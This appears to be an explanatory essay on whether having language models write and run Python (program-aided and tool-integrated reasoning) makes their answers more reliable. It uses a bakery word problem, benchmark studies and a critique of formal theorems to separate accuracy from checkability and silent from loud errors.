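# Does Running Generated Code Make AI Answers More Trustworthy?

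## How a model answers a question by writing and running a program

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. When a question involves a calculation, the model can reason in ordinary language and do the arithmetic as part of the text, which researchers call chain of thought. Or it can write a short program, usually in Python, and pass it to a code interpreter, a tool that runs the program and returns the output to the model. Researchers use the term tool-integrated reasoning when a model alternates between text and calls to a tool.

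When a model adds 93 and 39 in text, it predicts the digits and can get one wrong. Running a program is attractive because the computer gets 132 every time. However, the computer can't check whether 132 answers the user's question.

### The bakery problem

*PAL* (short for program-aided language models), by Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), was one of the papers that introduced the method. It opens with a school word problem. A bakery bakes 200 loaves. It sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 unsold ones. How many loaves does the bakery have left?

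The chain of thought in the paper adds 93 and 39 to get 132 loaves sold, and then computes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62, where 6 is the number of loaves returned. The right answer is 74, because returned loaves go back into the bakery's stock. The model's arithmetic is correct, but it subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them.

A program in the style of the paper looks like this:

```python
loaves_baked = 200
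loaves_sold_morning = 93
loaves_sold_afternoon = 39
loaves_returned = 6
answer = (loaves_baked - loaves_sold_morning
          - loaves_sold_afternoon + loaves_returned)
print(answer)
```

The computer runs the program and prints 74. If the plus sign before `loaves_returned` is changed to a minus, the program is still valid Python and still runs, but it prints 62.

The answer in this example is right because of the plus sign, which the model chose while writing the program, before any computer had run it. That makes it a slightly odd example of the benefit of handing arithmetic to a machine, since the wrong answer it shows contains no arithmetic slip, though the paper's experiments with large numbers turned up plenty. Gao and colleagues state plainly that the final answer is accurate "given the correctly predicted programmatic steps".

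The long variable names also help the model. The Python interpreter treats `loaves_returned` the same as `x`, but the model solved fewer problems when the researchers replaced the descriptive names with meaningless ones, presumably because a name like `loaves_returned` keeps the code tied to the loaves in the question.

### Translation, execution, reporting

Answering a question with a program takes three steps, each of which can fail on its own. In the translation step, the model turns the question into a program. In the execution step, the computer runs the program and produces an output. In the reporting step, that output becomes the answer the user reads.

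The minus sign is an error in translating the question into code. A model can also overlook the returned loaves and get 68, or copy 93 twice and get 20. Whether 68 is wrong is less clear, because the question never says that the grocery store's loaves were among the 132 sold. If the store had them on consignment, so that they still belonged to the bakery and hadn't been counted as sold, 68 would be right. Most readers assume the loaves were counted as sold without noticing that they have assumed it. The program also depends on this assumption when it adds the returned loaves, but its output, "74", doesn't show that.

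Most execution failures are obvious. If the model types `loaves_retuned` in the last line, Python stops with an error message because no variable of that name exists. A program can also run out of time or memory, or need a software library that the machine lacks. A more serious problem can arise when a program runs with a value left over from earlier code. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the developer documentation for code run by its Claude models, explains that variables can keep their values from one request to the next in newer versions of the tool. If an earlier question in the same session set `loaves_returned` to 60, and the new program leaves out the line that sets it to 6, the program uses the old value and prints the wrong answer, 128, instead of crashing as it would on a fresh machine.

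A reporting failure occurs when the model misstates the program's output. For example, a program might print 132 for loaves sold and 74 for loaves left, and the model might then tell the user that 132 loaves are left. The 2022 method left little room for this error because the program's output was the answer. Today's assistants write a sentence or a page around the output, and may attach files. Anthropic warns developers that the tool returns only files the program saved in a particular folder, and that Claude doesn't see the list of returned files. A model could therefore tell the user about a spreadsheet that they never receive. The documentation suggests having the program print the folder's contents so that the model can check which files are there.

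### Loud failures and silent errors

A loud failure, such as the one caused by the misspelled variable, shows up as an error message, a crash or a missing result. A silent error, such as the 62, is a wrong result that arrives in the expected form with no sign that anything went wrong.

After each command, the tool that Anthropic documents returns whatever the program printed, any error messages, and a return code, which is 0 for success and another number for failure. "Success" means that the program ran to its end, so the programs with the plus sign and the minus sign both return 0, even though one prints 62 and the other 74.

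The user may not see an error even when the program reports one, because the error message goes to the model first and the user may see only the finished text. A program can also be written to suppress its own errors. Python lets a programmer write, in effect, "if this line fails, carry on with zero". A bakery program with such a line might fail to read the number of returned loaves from a file, use 0 instead, and print 68, a plausible number, when it should have crashed.

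Silent errors also occur in written reasoning, as in the chain of thought that ended in 62. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early mistake passes through the later steps of such reasoning and nothing prompts a correction. Some mistakes that would go unnoticed in prose, such as using an undefined quantity, stop a program when it runs.

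### From a single run to a loop

Gao and colleagues ran each program once, after the model had finished writing it, and took the result as the answer without returning it to the model. They noted that one could instead run the program in pieces and feed each result back to the model, but they chose the single run for simplicity.

Developers now normally feed the program's results back to the model. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces how this practice developed. A method called ReAct, from the same period as PAL, had models cycle through a thought, an action and an observation of what the action produced. Developers at first got this behaviour by putting instructions and examples in the prompt. From 2023 they increasingly trained models on recorded examples of tool use. More recently they have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model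 for good outcomes and so can teach it when a tool call is worth making.

A model with a code interpreter first decides whether a program would help. If so, it writes one and runs it in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from other systems. The model then reads the output or error message as text. It can correct the program, write another that builds on the result, or stop and answer. According to Anthropic, Claude runs code for calculations with large numbers or many steps, for data analysis and for simulations, but answers simple arithmetic directly. Under that guidance, Claude would probably answer the bakery problem today without writing a program.

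The loop is good at fixing errors that produce an error message. OpenAI's documentation, *Code Interpreter*, gives the example of a model that keeps rewriting and rerunning failed code "until it succeeds". The error message shows the model that something is wrong and often includes the line number. When a program runs but gives a wrong answer, the model can look at the result, which it couldn't do with a single run, but there is no error message to alert it. A negative number of loaves might make the model recheck its program, but a plausible number like 62 gives it no reason to.

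A model sometimes works out an answer before it writes the program. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of waste in tool-integrated reasoning, includes a case in which Qwen3-235B-Thinking used Python only to confirm what it had already worked out. If a model has already subtracted the returned loaves in its reasoning, it can easily write the same step into the confirming program, which will then also return 62.

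A loop also gives a mistake more steps to travel through. Cai and colleagues offer a simple formula for this, as a way of thinking rather than a measured law:

e(t+1) = J(t) · e(t) + ε(t)

Here e(t) is the error after step t, J(t) is the factor by which the next step stretches or shrinks it, and ε(t) is the new error that step adds. Suppose the next question is what the bakery's remaining loaves are worth at $4 each. The error so far is −12 loaves, because the count is 62 instead of 74. The computer multiplies exactly, so ε(t) is zero. J(t) is 4, so the valuation is $248 instead of $296, which is $48 too low. Exact execution adds no new error to a calculation like this one, but it still multiplies the old error.

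### How common code execution has become

Assistants now routinely run code, as do agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use code to reason, act and check results, not just to meet a user's request for code. Code also runs where a user would not expect it. According to Anthropic, when Claude uses its current web search tool, it runs code to filter the search results before they enter the text it works from, so even a purely factual question can cause a program to run.

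Few figures show how often models run code to answer questions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and found that software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. This is at best indirect evidence, because downloads don't measure how often a tool is run and many software tools don't execute programs. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It gave models competition mathematics problems and let them choose whether to use a code interpreter. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%. The researchers had selected problems on which Python helps, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models run code for everyday questions.

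### What makes an answer trustworthy

"Trustworthy" can mean several things, and running code does not push them all in the same direction. Four properties need separate names:

- The answer is usually right. Over many questions of the same sort, most answers are correct.
- Confidence tracks correctness. Of the answers that a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% turn out to be right. The technical term is calibration.
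- Errors show themselves. When an answer is wrong, something gives it away before anyone relies on it.
- Someone else can check the answer. A person who had no part in producing it can follow how it came about and find a mistake if there is one.

In the bakery example, a program helps with the last of these if the user can see it and reads a little Python, because the wrong sign is visible next to `loaves_returned`. If the assistant shows only "62 loaves", the user can't see the wrong sign.

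A more accurate system can make errors that are harder to notice. One assistant might answer 95 questions in 100 correctly but give five wrong answers that look exactly like the rest. Another might answer 80 correctly and print an error message for the other 20. Someone doing the bakery's accounts might still prefer the second, because its failures take a few minutes to deal with and never end up in the books.

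Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that two agents can have the same accuracy score even if one fails predictably on certain tasks and the other fails at random. They tested 15 models and measured, separately from accuracy, whether the models behaved the same way on repeated runs, coped with changed conditions, and gave confidence figures that matched their results. Recent gains in capability had brought only small gains on these measures. The study shows that accuracy and reliability can differ, but it did not compare answers with and without code, so the effect of a code interpreter on either remains unknown from this work.

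Fatahi Bayat and colleagues made that comparison and found that code improved the first property but worsened the last. They ran seven models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,000 competition problems, with and without a code interpreter. With code, the average share of correct final answers rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, and the share for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 45.1% to 64.4%. But among problems with correct final answers, the written solutions produced with code tended to include less reasoning. For example, when a problem asks for the smallest possible value of some quantity, a model with an interpreter may have a program try many values and report the smallest it found. The number can be right, but the solution gives no argument that nothing smaller exists, so the reader can check only the number.

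The evidence for this loss is weaker than the evidence for the gain. On average, solutions written with code left out 48.8% of the steps in a reference solution, only slightly more than the 46.2% left out by solutions without code. Final answers can be checked against an answer key, but the ratings of the reasoning came largely from another model, GPT-5. In GPT-5's head-to-head comparisons, solutions without code did better for five of the seven models. The result was close to a tie for o4-mini, and solutions with code did clearly better for Claude Opus 4.

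## What exact execution adds

Models often work out the right steps for a calculation and then make mistakes carrying them out. If the model writes the steps as code and a Python interpreter executes them exactly, those mistakes should disappear. Another 2022 paper, *Program of Thoughts* by Chen, Ma and colleagues, came out shortly after PAL and summarizes the idea in its subtitle as "disentangling computation from reasoning". Gao and colleagues considered the two methods conceptually similar, but noted that Chen's group had tested theirs only on mathematical problems. Researchers still trace the approach to both papers, as *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) does.

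The strength of the argument depends on how many of a model's errors are calculation mistakes, and on whether writing a program introduces new ones.

### How many errors are arithmetic errors?

Gao and colleagues tried both methods with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. On GSM8K, a standard set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, Codex solved 65.6% with chain of thought and 72.0% with PAL. With the interpreter doing the arithmetic, 28% of the answers were still wrong, which suggests that most of Codex's errors on these problems were reasoning errors.

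More than half of PAL's 6.4-point gain seems to have come from writing the plan as code rather than from exact arithmetic. In earlier work that Gao and colleagues cite, Codex with chain of thought gained only 2.3 points on the same problems when given a calculator, which corrects the arithmetic but leaves the plan in prose.

The arithmetic in GSM8K is easy because half the numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8. GSM-Hard, a harder version, replaces one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. On GSM-Hard, accuracy fell to 23.1% with chain of thought but only to 61.2% with PAL.

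The large numbers could have caused errors in Codex's arithmetic or its reasoning. To find out which, Gao and colleagues compared its chains of thought for the original and large-number versions of 25 questions. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of the 25, and they concluded that arithmetic was the main problem. In one question, a bag marked $3,921,772.0722 is discounted by 5%. Codex correctly set up the calculation as 95% of the price but gave $3,730,654.0682 instead of about $3,725,683.

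The check is less strict than it sounds. The paper prints five of the 25 cases and labels the reasoning identical in four of them. In one of those four, Codex multiplied 200 pounds of onions by $409,201 and got the right result, so that case wasn't a failure. In another, about contact lenses, Codex ignored a 10% discount in the small-number version and applied it in the large-number version, so the reasoning wasn't identical, and it was wrong both times. Still, the 38-point gap between the two methods on GSM-Hard supports the same conclusion as the count.

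In a further experiment, Codex wrote the Python program and then predicted its output without an interpreter. It solved 23.2% of GSM8K this way, against 72.0% when the interpreter ran the code. This comparison somewhat overstates the interpreter's benefit, because Codex had to go straight from the program to the final number. When it writes down each intermediate result in a chain of thought, it solves 65.6% without an interpreter.

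The benefit extended to counting. When asked for the number of vegetables in a list such as a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower and three fridges, Codex was right 73.0% of the time with chain of thought and 96.7% with PAL. The model still had to decide which items were vegetables, and the interpreter only added up the items the model had selected.

### Where GSM-Hard's answers came from

Every altered question in GSM-Hard needed a new correct answer, and working out all 1,319 by hand was impractical, so Gao and colleagues used PAL for most of them. Where a PAL program had answered the original question correctly, which happened 71% of the time, they put the large number into that program, ran it and took the output as correct. For each of the other questions, they had Codex write up to 100 new programs until one gave the original answer, then ran that program with the large number. They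 worked out the last 50 answers by hand. About 96% of the answer key therefore came from PAL, the method being tested.

An answer key made this way can favour programs. Suppose a question calls for adding 2, but the program multiplies by 2. If the starting number is 2, the program prints the right answer, 4, by luck. If the starting number is then changed to 5,000,000, the program prints 10,000,000 instead of 5,000,002. That wrong answer goes into the key, so PAL gets credit for repeating the mistake and a correct chain of thought is marked wrong. The risk is greatest for the 330 or so questions on which Codex had many tries, since each try was another chance of a lucky match.

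Some of the altered questions also make no sense. One asks how many yellow bumper cars there are at a rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red. A program that follows the original steps prints −46,593,607. Someone reasoning in words might reply that the question is impossible, but that reply would count as an error under the answer key.

The bias is probably small compared with the result. The researchers checked 25 of the programs by hand and found all of them correct. If those 25 were a random sample, the true share of faulty programs could still be as high as 11%, but that would explain at most about 11 of the 38 points.

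The key also allows a check on PAL that the paper doesn't carry out. If Codex had written the same programs for the altered questions, changing only the number, PAL would have matched the key at least 71% of the time, but it matched 61.2% of the time. So in about one question in ten, the unusual number seems to have led Codex to write a different program, an error that exact execution can't prevent.

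### What the interpreter does exactly

Python adds and multiplies whole numbers exactly, however long they are. It stores most decimal fractions, such as 0.1, as very close approximations, which rarely matters when calculating a price. Even when a program's steps are carried out exactly, the result can be approximate because the method itself is.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give an example. A model had to count the pairs (m, n), each number up to 100, for which a polygon with m sides of one length and n sides of another fits inside a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The model turned the geometry into an equation and wrote a program to look for solutions for all 10,000 pairs, which no one could do reliably in prose. The program printed 940, and the model gave that as its answer. The interpreter would run the program's test perfectly every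 time, but the test only checked whether a curve had opposite signs at the two ends of an interval, so it would miss a curve that crosses zero twice in between.

Writing a program also takes skill that a model may lack. Gao and colleagues tried PAL on GSM8K with three successive OpenAI models trained mainly on ordinary language:

| Method | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
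| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 26.5% | 46.9% | 65.3% |
| PAL | 8.6% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

The oldest model wrote code so poorly that it got two thirds fewer answers right when it delegated the work to code. PAL still helped the newest model, but by less than 5 points, because that model was much better at working in prose than the older ones.

### What current models gain from Python

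If the trend in that table had continued, code would by now add almost nothing on grade-school problems. The gain has lasted longer on hard mathematics. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with and without code. Code raised the model's score from 75.0% to 78.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. On the much harder AIME 2024, 30 problems from a contest for strong American high-school students, code raised it from 8.1% to 25.8%.

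A 2026 comparison uses APEX 2025, a set of 12 extremely hard problems. On Wizwand's leaderboard *Mathematical Reasoning on APEX 2025*, the 4-billion-parameter model TRICE-4B scores 13.9% with tools and 5.6% without. TRICE-30B, more than seven times as large, scores 16.7% with tools, so tools made more difference than size. However, every score near the top of the leaderboard is a multiple of 1/36, which would result from giving each model three attempts at each problem. If the test worked that way, TRICE-4B got five of 36 attempts right with tools and two without.

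Researchers usually allow more attempts than that. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares models with and without a Python sandbox on five contest benchmarks, including APEX 2025, and allows eight attempts per question. With the sandbox, a model can make up to 128 tool calls per attempt.

Some small models now do almost all their reasoning in code. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model, THINC-4B, that plans briefly in words and then reasons in Python. It averages 78.1% on five contest benchmarks, more than the other models in the paper, and 99.2% of its final answers come directly from the interpreter's output. The researchers tested only models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and only on competition mathematics.

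Tools also helped a much stronger model on tasks outside mathematics. *Section 6*, an outside summary of Anthropic's own test results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 86.1% of questions about scientific charts correctly without tools and 93.2% with them. The older Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61.5% to 78.9%. The stronger model gained fewer points, but tools removed about half of each model's errors. On a test of finding small elements in screenshots, tools removed 60% of Opus 4.6's errors and 65% of Mythos Preview's. On these two tests, at least, the share of errors that tools removed didn't shrink as the model improved.

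Comparable figures for the hardest mathematics are difficult to produce. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI requires a model to submit its answer as a Python function, so even a model that reasons entirely in words has to write some code. The June 2026 edition of ArXivMath, which draws its questions from new research papers, separates runs with and without tools, according to LLM Reference (2026), but it has only 49 problems, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

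*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that tools raise accuracy where a program can answer the question, but that comparisons between models with tools and reasoning without them depend more on the prompt's wording. A gain measured with a single prompt may be partly due to that wording.

### A theorem about what tools put within reach

Wu and colleagues had argued that reinforcement learning limits a text-only model to solutions it could produce before training. In response, Lin and Xu wanted to explain why code helps and to prove that it lets a model produce solutions it otherwise couldn't.

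Lin and Xu's proof is about trajectories. A trajectory is everything that appears in one attempt at a question, including the text, any programs and any output. A model's support is the set of trajectories to which it gives a probability above zero. This set is very large because a language model gives a tiny probability to almost any string of text. They therefore also use the empirical support, which contains only trajectories with a probability of at least a threshold ε, for example one in a thousand.

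According to the theorem, there is a threshold ε and a family of problems for which the text-only model's empirical support, meaning the outputs it produces with probability at least ε, is a strict subset of the tool model's. On these problems, the tool model's support contains every output in the text-only model's support and at least one more.

To show the "something more", they use a random oracle, an imaginary black box that cryptographers use in proofs. Give it an input it hasn't seen before, and it returns a random string of m bits, each string being equally likely. Give it the same input again, and it returns the same string. Suppose that solving a problem requires the oracle's output for an input x. A model with access to the oracle asks for it. A text-only model has to guess, and guesses right with probability 2^−m. If y* is a correct trajectory containing that output, p its probability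 under the tool model and q its probability under the text-only model, then

q(y*) = p(y*) · 2^−m

If m = 20 and the tool model produces a solution y* half the time, the text-only model produces it about once in two million attempts. Any threshold between those two probabilities puts y* inside the tool model's empirical support but outside the text-only model's.

This half of the proof works, but the other half has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that the tool model can produce everything the text-only model can because it could simply never call the tool. That shows that each text trajectory has a probability above zero, but not that the probability reaches the threshold ε. Suppose a text-only model writes a certain proof once in 100 attempts, and a model that nearly always runs Python writes the same proof once in 10,000. If ε is one in 1,000, the proof is in the first model's empirical support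 but not in the second's. The theorem therefore holds for what a model with a tool could do if it used the tool only when needed, but not automatically for every model that has one.

A random oracle also differs from Python because its outputs follow no rule, so no program can compute them. The proof is therefore about a tool that holds information the model lacks. Lin and Xu call the oracle an idealisation of hash functions such as SHA-256, which scramble data into a string of fixed length. But SHA-256 is a published algorithm, and a model could in principle follow it step by step in text. For ordinary calculation, the case for tools has to rest on how long it would take the model to work through the steps that way.

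### The token budget

Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and can handle only a limited number at once. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while checking them one by one in prose takes at least ten million. Lin and Xu call a strategy feasible under a budget B if the model has some chance of carrying it out in at most B tokens, counting the question, the model's text, and the tool's input and output.

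Their second theorem is that for any non-trivial class of algorithmic problems there is a problem size n_B such that, for any budget B, the tool model has strictly more feasible strategies. Read literally, this means that a single size puts text at a disadvantage under every budget, which is false because a large enough budget covers any size. If checking each number takes 20 tokens, a budget of 100,000 tokens covers 5,000 numbers, and a budget of a million covers 50,000.

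The proof shows something else. It starts with a budget and then finds a size too large for it:

- as stated: there is an n such that, for every B, the program fits and the prose doesn't;
- as proved: for every B there is an n such that the program fits and the prose doesn't.

Only the second is true, and the name n_B suggests that Lin and Xu meant that one. Their main point still holds once the slip is corrected, but the theorem sets no fixed boundary beyond which calculation in text must fail, and a model with a longer context can do more calculation in text.

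The theorem also compares methods, not answers. A text-only model can't write out every addition needed to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000,000, but it can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. The formula is a different strategy under Lin and Xu's definitions, so the theorem still holds even though the model gets the right answer.

A short program doesn't always mean a small token count either. One of their examples is a single line of Python that solves 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns. That line is enough if the million coefficients are in a file, but if the user types them into the question, they use up the token budget whether or not the model writes code. The budget also doesn't limit computing time, so a three-line search that would run for a thousand years counts as feasible.

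### Within reach and actually returned

To test the theory, Lin and Xu measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to use Python, and compared it with the original model working in text. Omni-MATH-512 in the table is a set of 512 especially difficult competition problems.

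| Test | 1 attempt, text | 1 attempt, Python | 256 attempts, text | 256 attempts, Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On the AIME tests, which have 30 problems each, the difference at 256 attempts is two or three problems. Omni-MATH-512 is stronger evidence. There the model with Python solved about half of the problems that the text-only model never solved in 256 attempts, and those it solved make up 15.4% of the whole set. The text-only model solved another 1.8% of the set that the model with Python never solved.

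The model with Python did about 9 points better at 256 attempts even on problems that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged to be abstract and poorly suited to computation. Lin and Xu take this as a sign that code helps with more than calculation, since a model can also use it to test a conjecture before relying on it.

Part of the difference could come from training, because only the Python model in this comparison had received any. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version but left it out of the pass@k test. Bai and colleagues help separate the two effects, because they tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after reinforcement learning, each time with and without code. Code raised pass@k on all four of their test sets. With many attempts, the best performer was the untrained model with a prompt inviting it to write Python, so the interpreter, not the training, widened the range of problems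 the model could solve. In a separate breakdown by topic, code barely helped with geometry.

The main objection is that showing a model can reach a correct solution doesn't show how often it returns a wrong one. Someone who asks a question gets one answer, not 256 answers and a way to identify the right one. A model with a 1% chance of being right on each attempt has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, but it still gives a wrong answer 99 times in 100. On Omni-MATH-512, the model with Python could reach a right answer to 82.0% of the problems, but almost half of its single attempts were wrong.

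The random-oracle proof has the same limitation, because it doesn't depend on y* being correct. If the model mistypes the input, the oracle returns the string for the mistyped input, which a text-only model would have had the same 2^−m chance of guessing. A tool therefore lets the model produce both right and wrong answers that it could otherwise only have guessed.

The two theorems show that a tool can make a model likely to produce some correct solutions that it would almost never produce with text alone, and that under any fixed token budget, some calculations fit only if a program does them. This is a good reason to expect higher scores on problems that need long calculations, but not to believe a particular output.

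A model trained by Bai and colleagues was right more often when all its code ran without an error, but still slightly less than half the time. The model made 960 attempts at AIME problems and got 345 right. All of its code ran without an error in 60.6% of the right attempts and 36.0% of the wrong ones. Everything therefore ran in about 430 attempts, of which 49% were right, compared with 26% of the attempts in which some code failed.

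## Choosing between code and text

A code interpreter can help only with the part of a question that a program can answer. A model with an interpreter must therefore choose whether to write a program, reason in words, or do both. The wording of a question rarely shows which will work.

### What a program can settle

One line of Python can count the r's in "strawberry" or multiply two long numbers correctly every time, because neither task requires interpretation.

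With other questions, a program helps but isn't enough. In one test question, Jane quit her job on March 20, 2020, and 176 days have passed since then. The task is to find the date one year before today. A program can count 176 days across months of different lengths, where it is easy to make a mistake. But someone must first understand that "today" means 176 days after Jane quit. That date is September 12, 2020, so the answer is September 12, 2019.

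When a question depends on meaning or common sense, a program has almost nothing to compute. Suppose a customer writes "Great, another update" and the company wants to know whether she is pleased. A program that looks for the word "great" would count the comment as praise, even if she meant it sarcastically.

*Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on the question about Jane. GPT-4o answered correctly in text. When it had to answer with a program, it wrote one that took the current date from the computer's clock and subtracted 365 days. The resulting date matched none of the five answer options.

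The researchers used 14 tasks that a program can in principle solve. The table shows GPT-4o's results on seven of them when the researchers told it to answer only in text and when they told it to answer only with a program, which they then ran.

| Task | Text only | Code only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplying numbers | 38% | 100% |
| Counting letters in a word | 71% | 100% |
| Planning a robot's path | 44% | 71% |
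| Geometry problems | 73% | 68% |
| Working out dates | 88% | 64% |
| Assigning robots to lift boxes | 57% | 30% |
| Game 24 (explained below) | 23% | 5% |

GPT-4o scored higher with text on nine of the 14 tasks and with code on the other five. A program can solve the box-lifting task, but GPT-4o often couldn't write one that did, and one of its attempts looped forever. Letting it reason in words before writing the program raised its score on that task from 30% to 68%, but cut its score on BoxNet, a similar robot task, from 37% to 1%.

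### How models chose in 2024

Chen's group compared seven existing ways of steering a model towards code or text. The simplest was to give the model only the question. In three others, the group told it to use only text, only code, or reasoning followed by code. In two more, they added a long prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and in the last they gave the model OpenAI's code interpreter and let it choose. They tested these methods on six models, although three had no built-in interpreter.

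No method was best overall. Four different methods were each best for at least one model, and the same prompt could have opposite effects on different models. With AutoGen's prompt before the question, GPT-4o got every multiplication right, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 1% right.

When GPT-4o was free to choose between code and text on the multiplication task, it scored 84%, compared with 100% when told to use code. It multiplied small numbers correctly in text and very large numbers correctly with a program. Its errors came in between, where the numbers were large enough to cause slips but GPT-4o still often answered in text. GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5 wrote a program for anything slightly difficult and made no mistakes.

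The smaller models also outperformed GPT-4o at Game 24, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24. GPT-4o answered every puzzle in text and solved 18%. GPT-4o-mini, which mostly wrote code, solved 62%, and GPT-3.5 did better still. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, meaning that the larger model overestimated its ability to solve the puzzles in text and so didn't write code.

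In the closest test of that explanation, each model rated its confidence in solving a task with code and with text, then used whichever it rated higher. Five of the six models would have done better by always writing code. The exception was GPT-4o, which did better by following its ratings than it would have by always using code or always using text. So GPT-4o could choose usefully when asked to compare the two, even though it often chose poorly without being asked.

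The best method in the study had the model answer once in text and once in code, then read both answers and write a final one. This beat text alone and code alone for four of the six models, but it used more tokens and time.

### Two programs for the same puzzle

Game 24 also shows why an instruction to use code can backfire. Given the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that tried different orders and operators until an expression equalled 24. Four numbers can be arranged in 24 orders, with 64 choices of operators and five ways to place the brackets, for a total of 7,680 expressions. A computer can check them all in a moment. One solution is 12 × (6 − 4) × 1.

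GPT-4o-mini also used Python on this puzzle, but it searched for a solution in text and ran code only to evaluate its guesses. After one failed guess, it tried (12 − 6) × 4 + 1 and then (6 × 4) − (12 − 1), which Python correctly evaluated as 25 and 13.

A program can work through thousands of possibilities without losing track, which is hard for a language model, or it can just do a sum that the model could probably have done anyway. A user who sees only that Python ran can't tell which of these it did.

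A single model can write either kind of program, depending on the prompt. Given 1, 3, 4 and 6 to combine into 24, and no instruction about code, GPT-3.5 wrote a program to search for a solution. When the researchers told it to use code, it first tried a few combinations in text and settled on (6 − 1) × (4 − 3), which it treated as equal to 24. It then wrote a program to calculate only that expression, which equals 5. The solution, 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), is hard to guess because it has an intermediate value of 1/4. A program that restates a guess still follows an instruction to use code, because the instruction only specifies a format.

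### Training a model to choose

Since then, researchers have trained models to choose between code and text instead of relying on a prompt. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gathered 144 reasoning and planning tasks for *R1-Code-Interpreter*, a follow-up with the same lead author. They used 107 to train models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and kept 37 for testing.

The 14-billion-parameter model scored 44.1% on the test tasks when it answered in text. With access to an interpreter but no training in how to use it, the model scored 44.4%. Training on worked examples from GPT-4o, which used text, used code or switched between the two, raised the score to 60.1%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.4%, slightly above GPT-4o with OpenAI's interpreter.

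The reward in that last stage depended almost entirely on whether the final answer was right, with small adjustments for format and for taking too many turns. It favoured neither code nor text, so the model had to learn from its results which to use.

Reinforcement learning worked poorly at first. It added up to 27.4 points with a single task, but only about 3 with all 107 tasks mixed together. The training method has the model answer a question several times and makes the better-than-average answers more likely. If every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong, no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from that question.

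The researchers' remedy was to start with the questions that had the most to teach. For each question they collected 20 answers, five from each of four set-ups: text only, code only, free choice, and free choice with guidance from a second copy of the model. If p is the share of right answers, the question's score is

Π = 4p(1 − p)

A question with 10 right answers out of 20 scores 1, one with 19 right scores 0.19, and one with 20 right scores 0. A question that the model always solves in code and never in text tends to score near 1, so the method favours questions where the choice between code and text matters. Ordering the training this way raised the average gain from reinforcement learning, across three model sizes, from 3.4 to 9.3 points.

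Part of the improvement must come from learning to solve such tasks at all, since the test tasks came from the same three collections as the training tasks. But a 7-billion-parameter model improved less when the researchers trained it on the same number of examples in text only or in code only. The trained 14-billion-parameter model also improved on graduate-level science questions, a kind it had not trained on, from 40.1% in text to 50.2%.

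*Agentic RL Scaling Law* (2025) describes models that began to write and run Python to solve math problems. They had seen no examples of tool use, and their training rewarded only the outcome.

### Recalculating what Python has returned

Models that reason at length before answering have a different problem, which is that they may work in text when they could run code. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly to reason in natural language. It used code on about half of a set of 100 problems. That rose to 90% when they added one sentence to the start of its reasoning, saying that it would solve the problem with several Python calls.

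The model used the interpreter wastefully. Sometimes it worked through a long calculation in text and then wrote a program to confirm the result. Other times it ran the program first and then redid the calculation in text.

Repeating a calculation doesn't catch a misread question. A model that had subtracted the returned loaves in the bakery problem would get 62 again, and would have to reread the question to find the mistake. Li and colleagues made the same distinction in their training. They went through the model's reasoning on 30 problems by hand and inserted remarks where it went astray. One remark was that there was no need to doubt Python's calculations, but they left in the model's checks on the logic of the code.

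Training on the hand-edited reasoning, which was meant to teach the models when to call Python and when to trust its output, mainly reduced the number of tokens they used. On contest problems, the reduction was about 30% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 50% for one with 1.5 billion. The models were no more accurate than those trained on reasoning produced with the single opening sentence. On five mathematics tests, the larger model averaged 81.3% after training on the hand-edited reasoning and 81.8% after training on the reasoning produced with that sentence.

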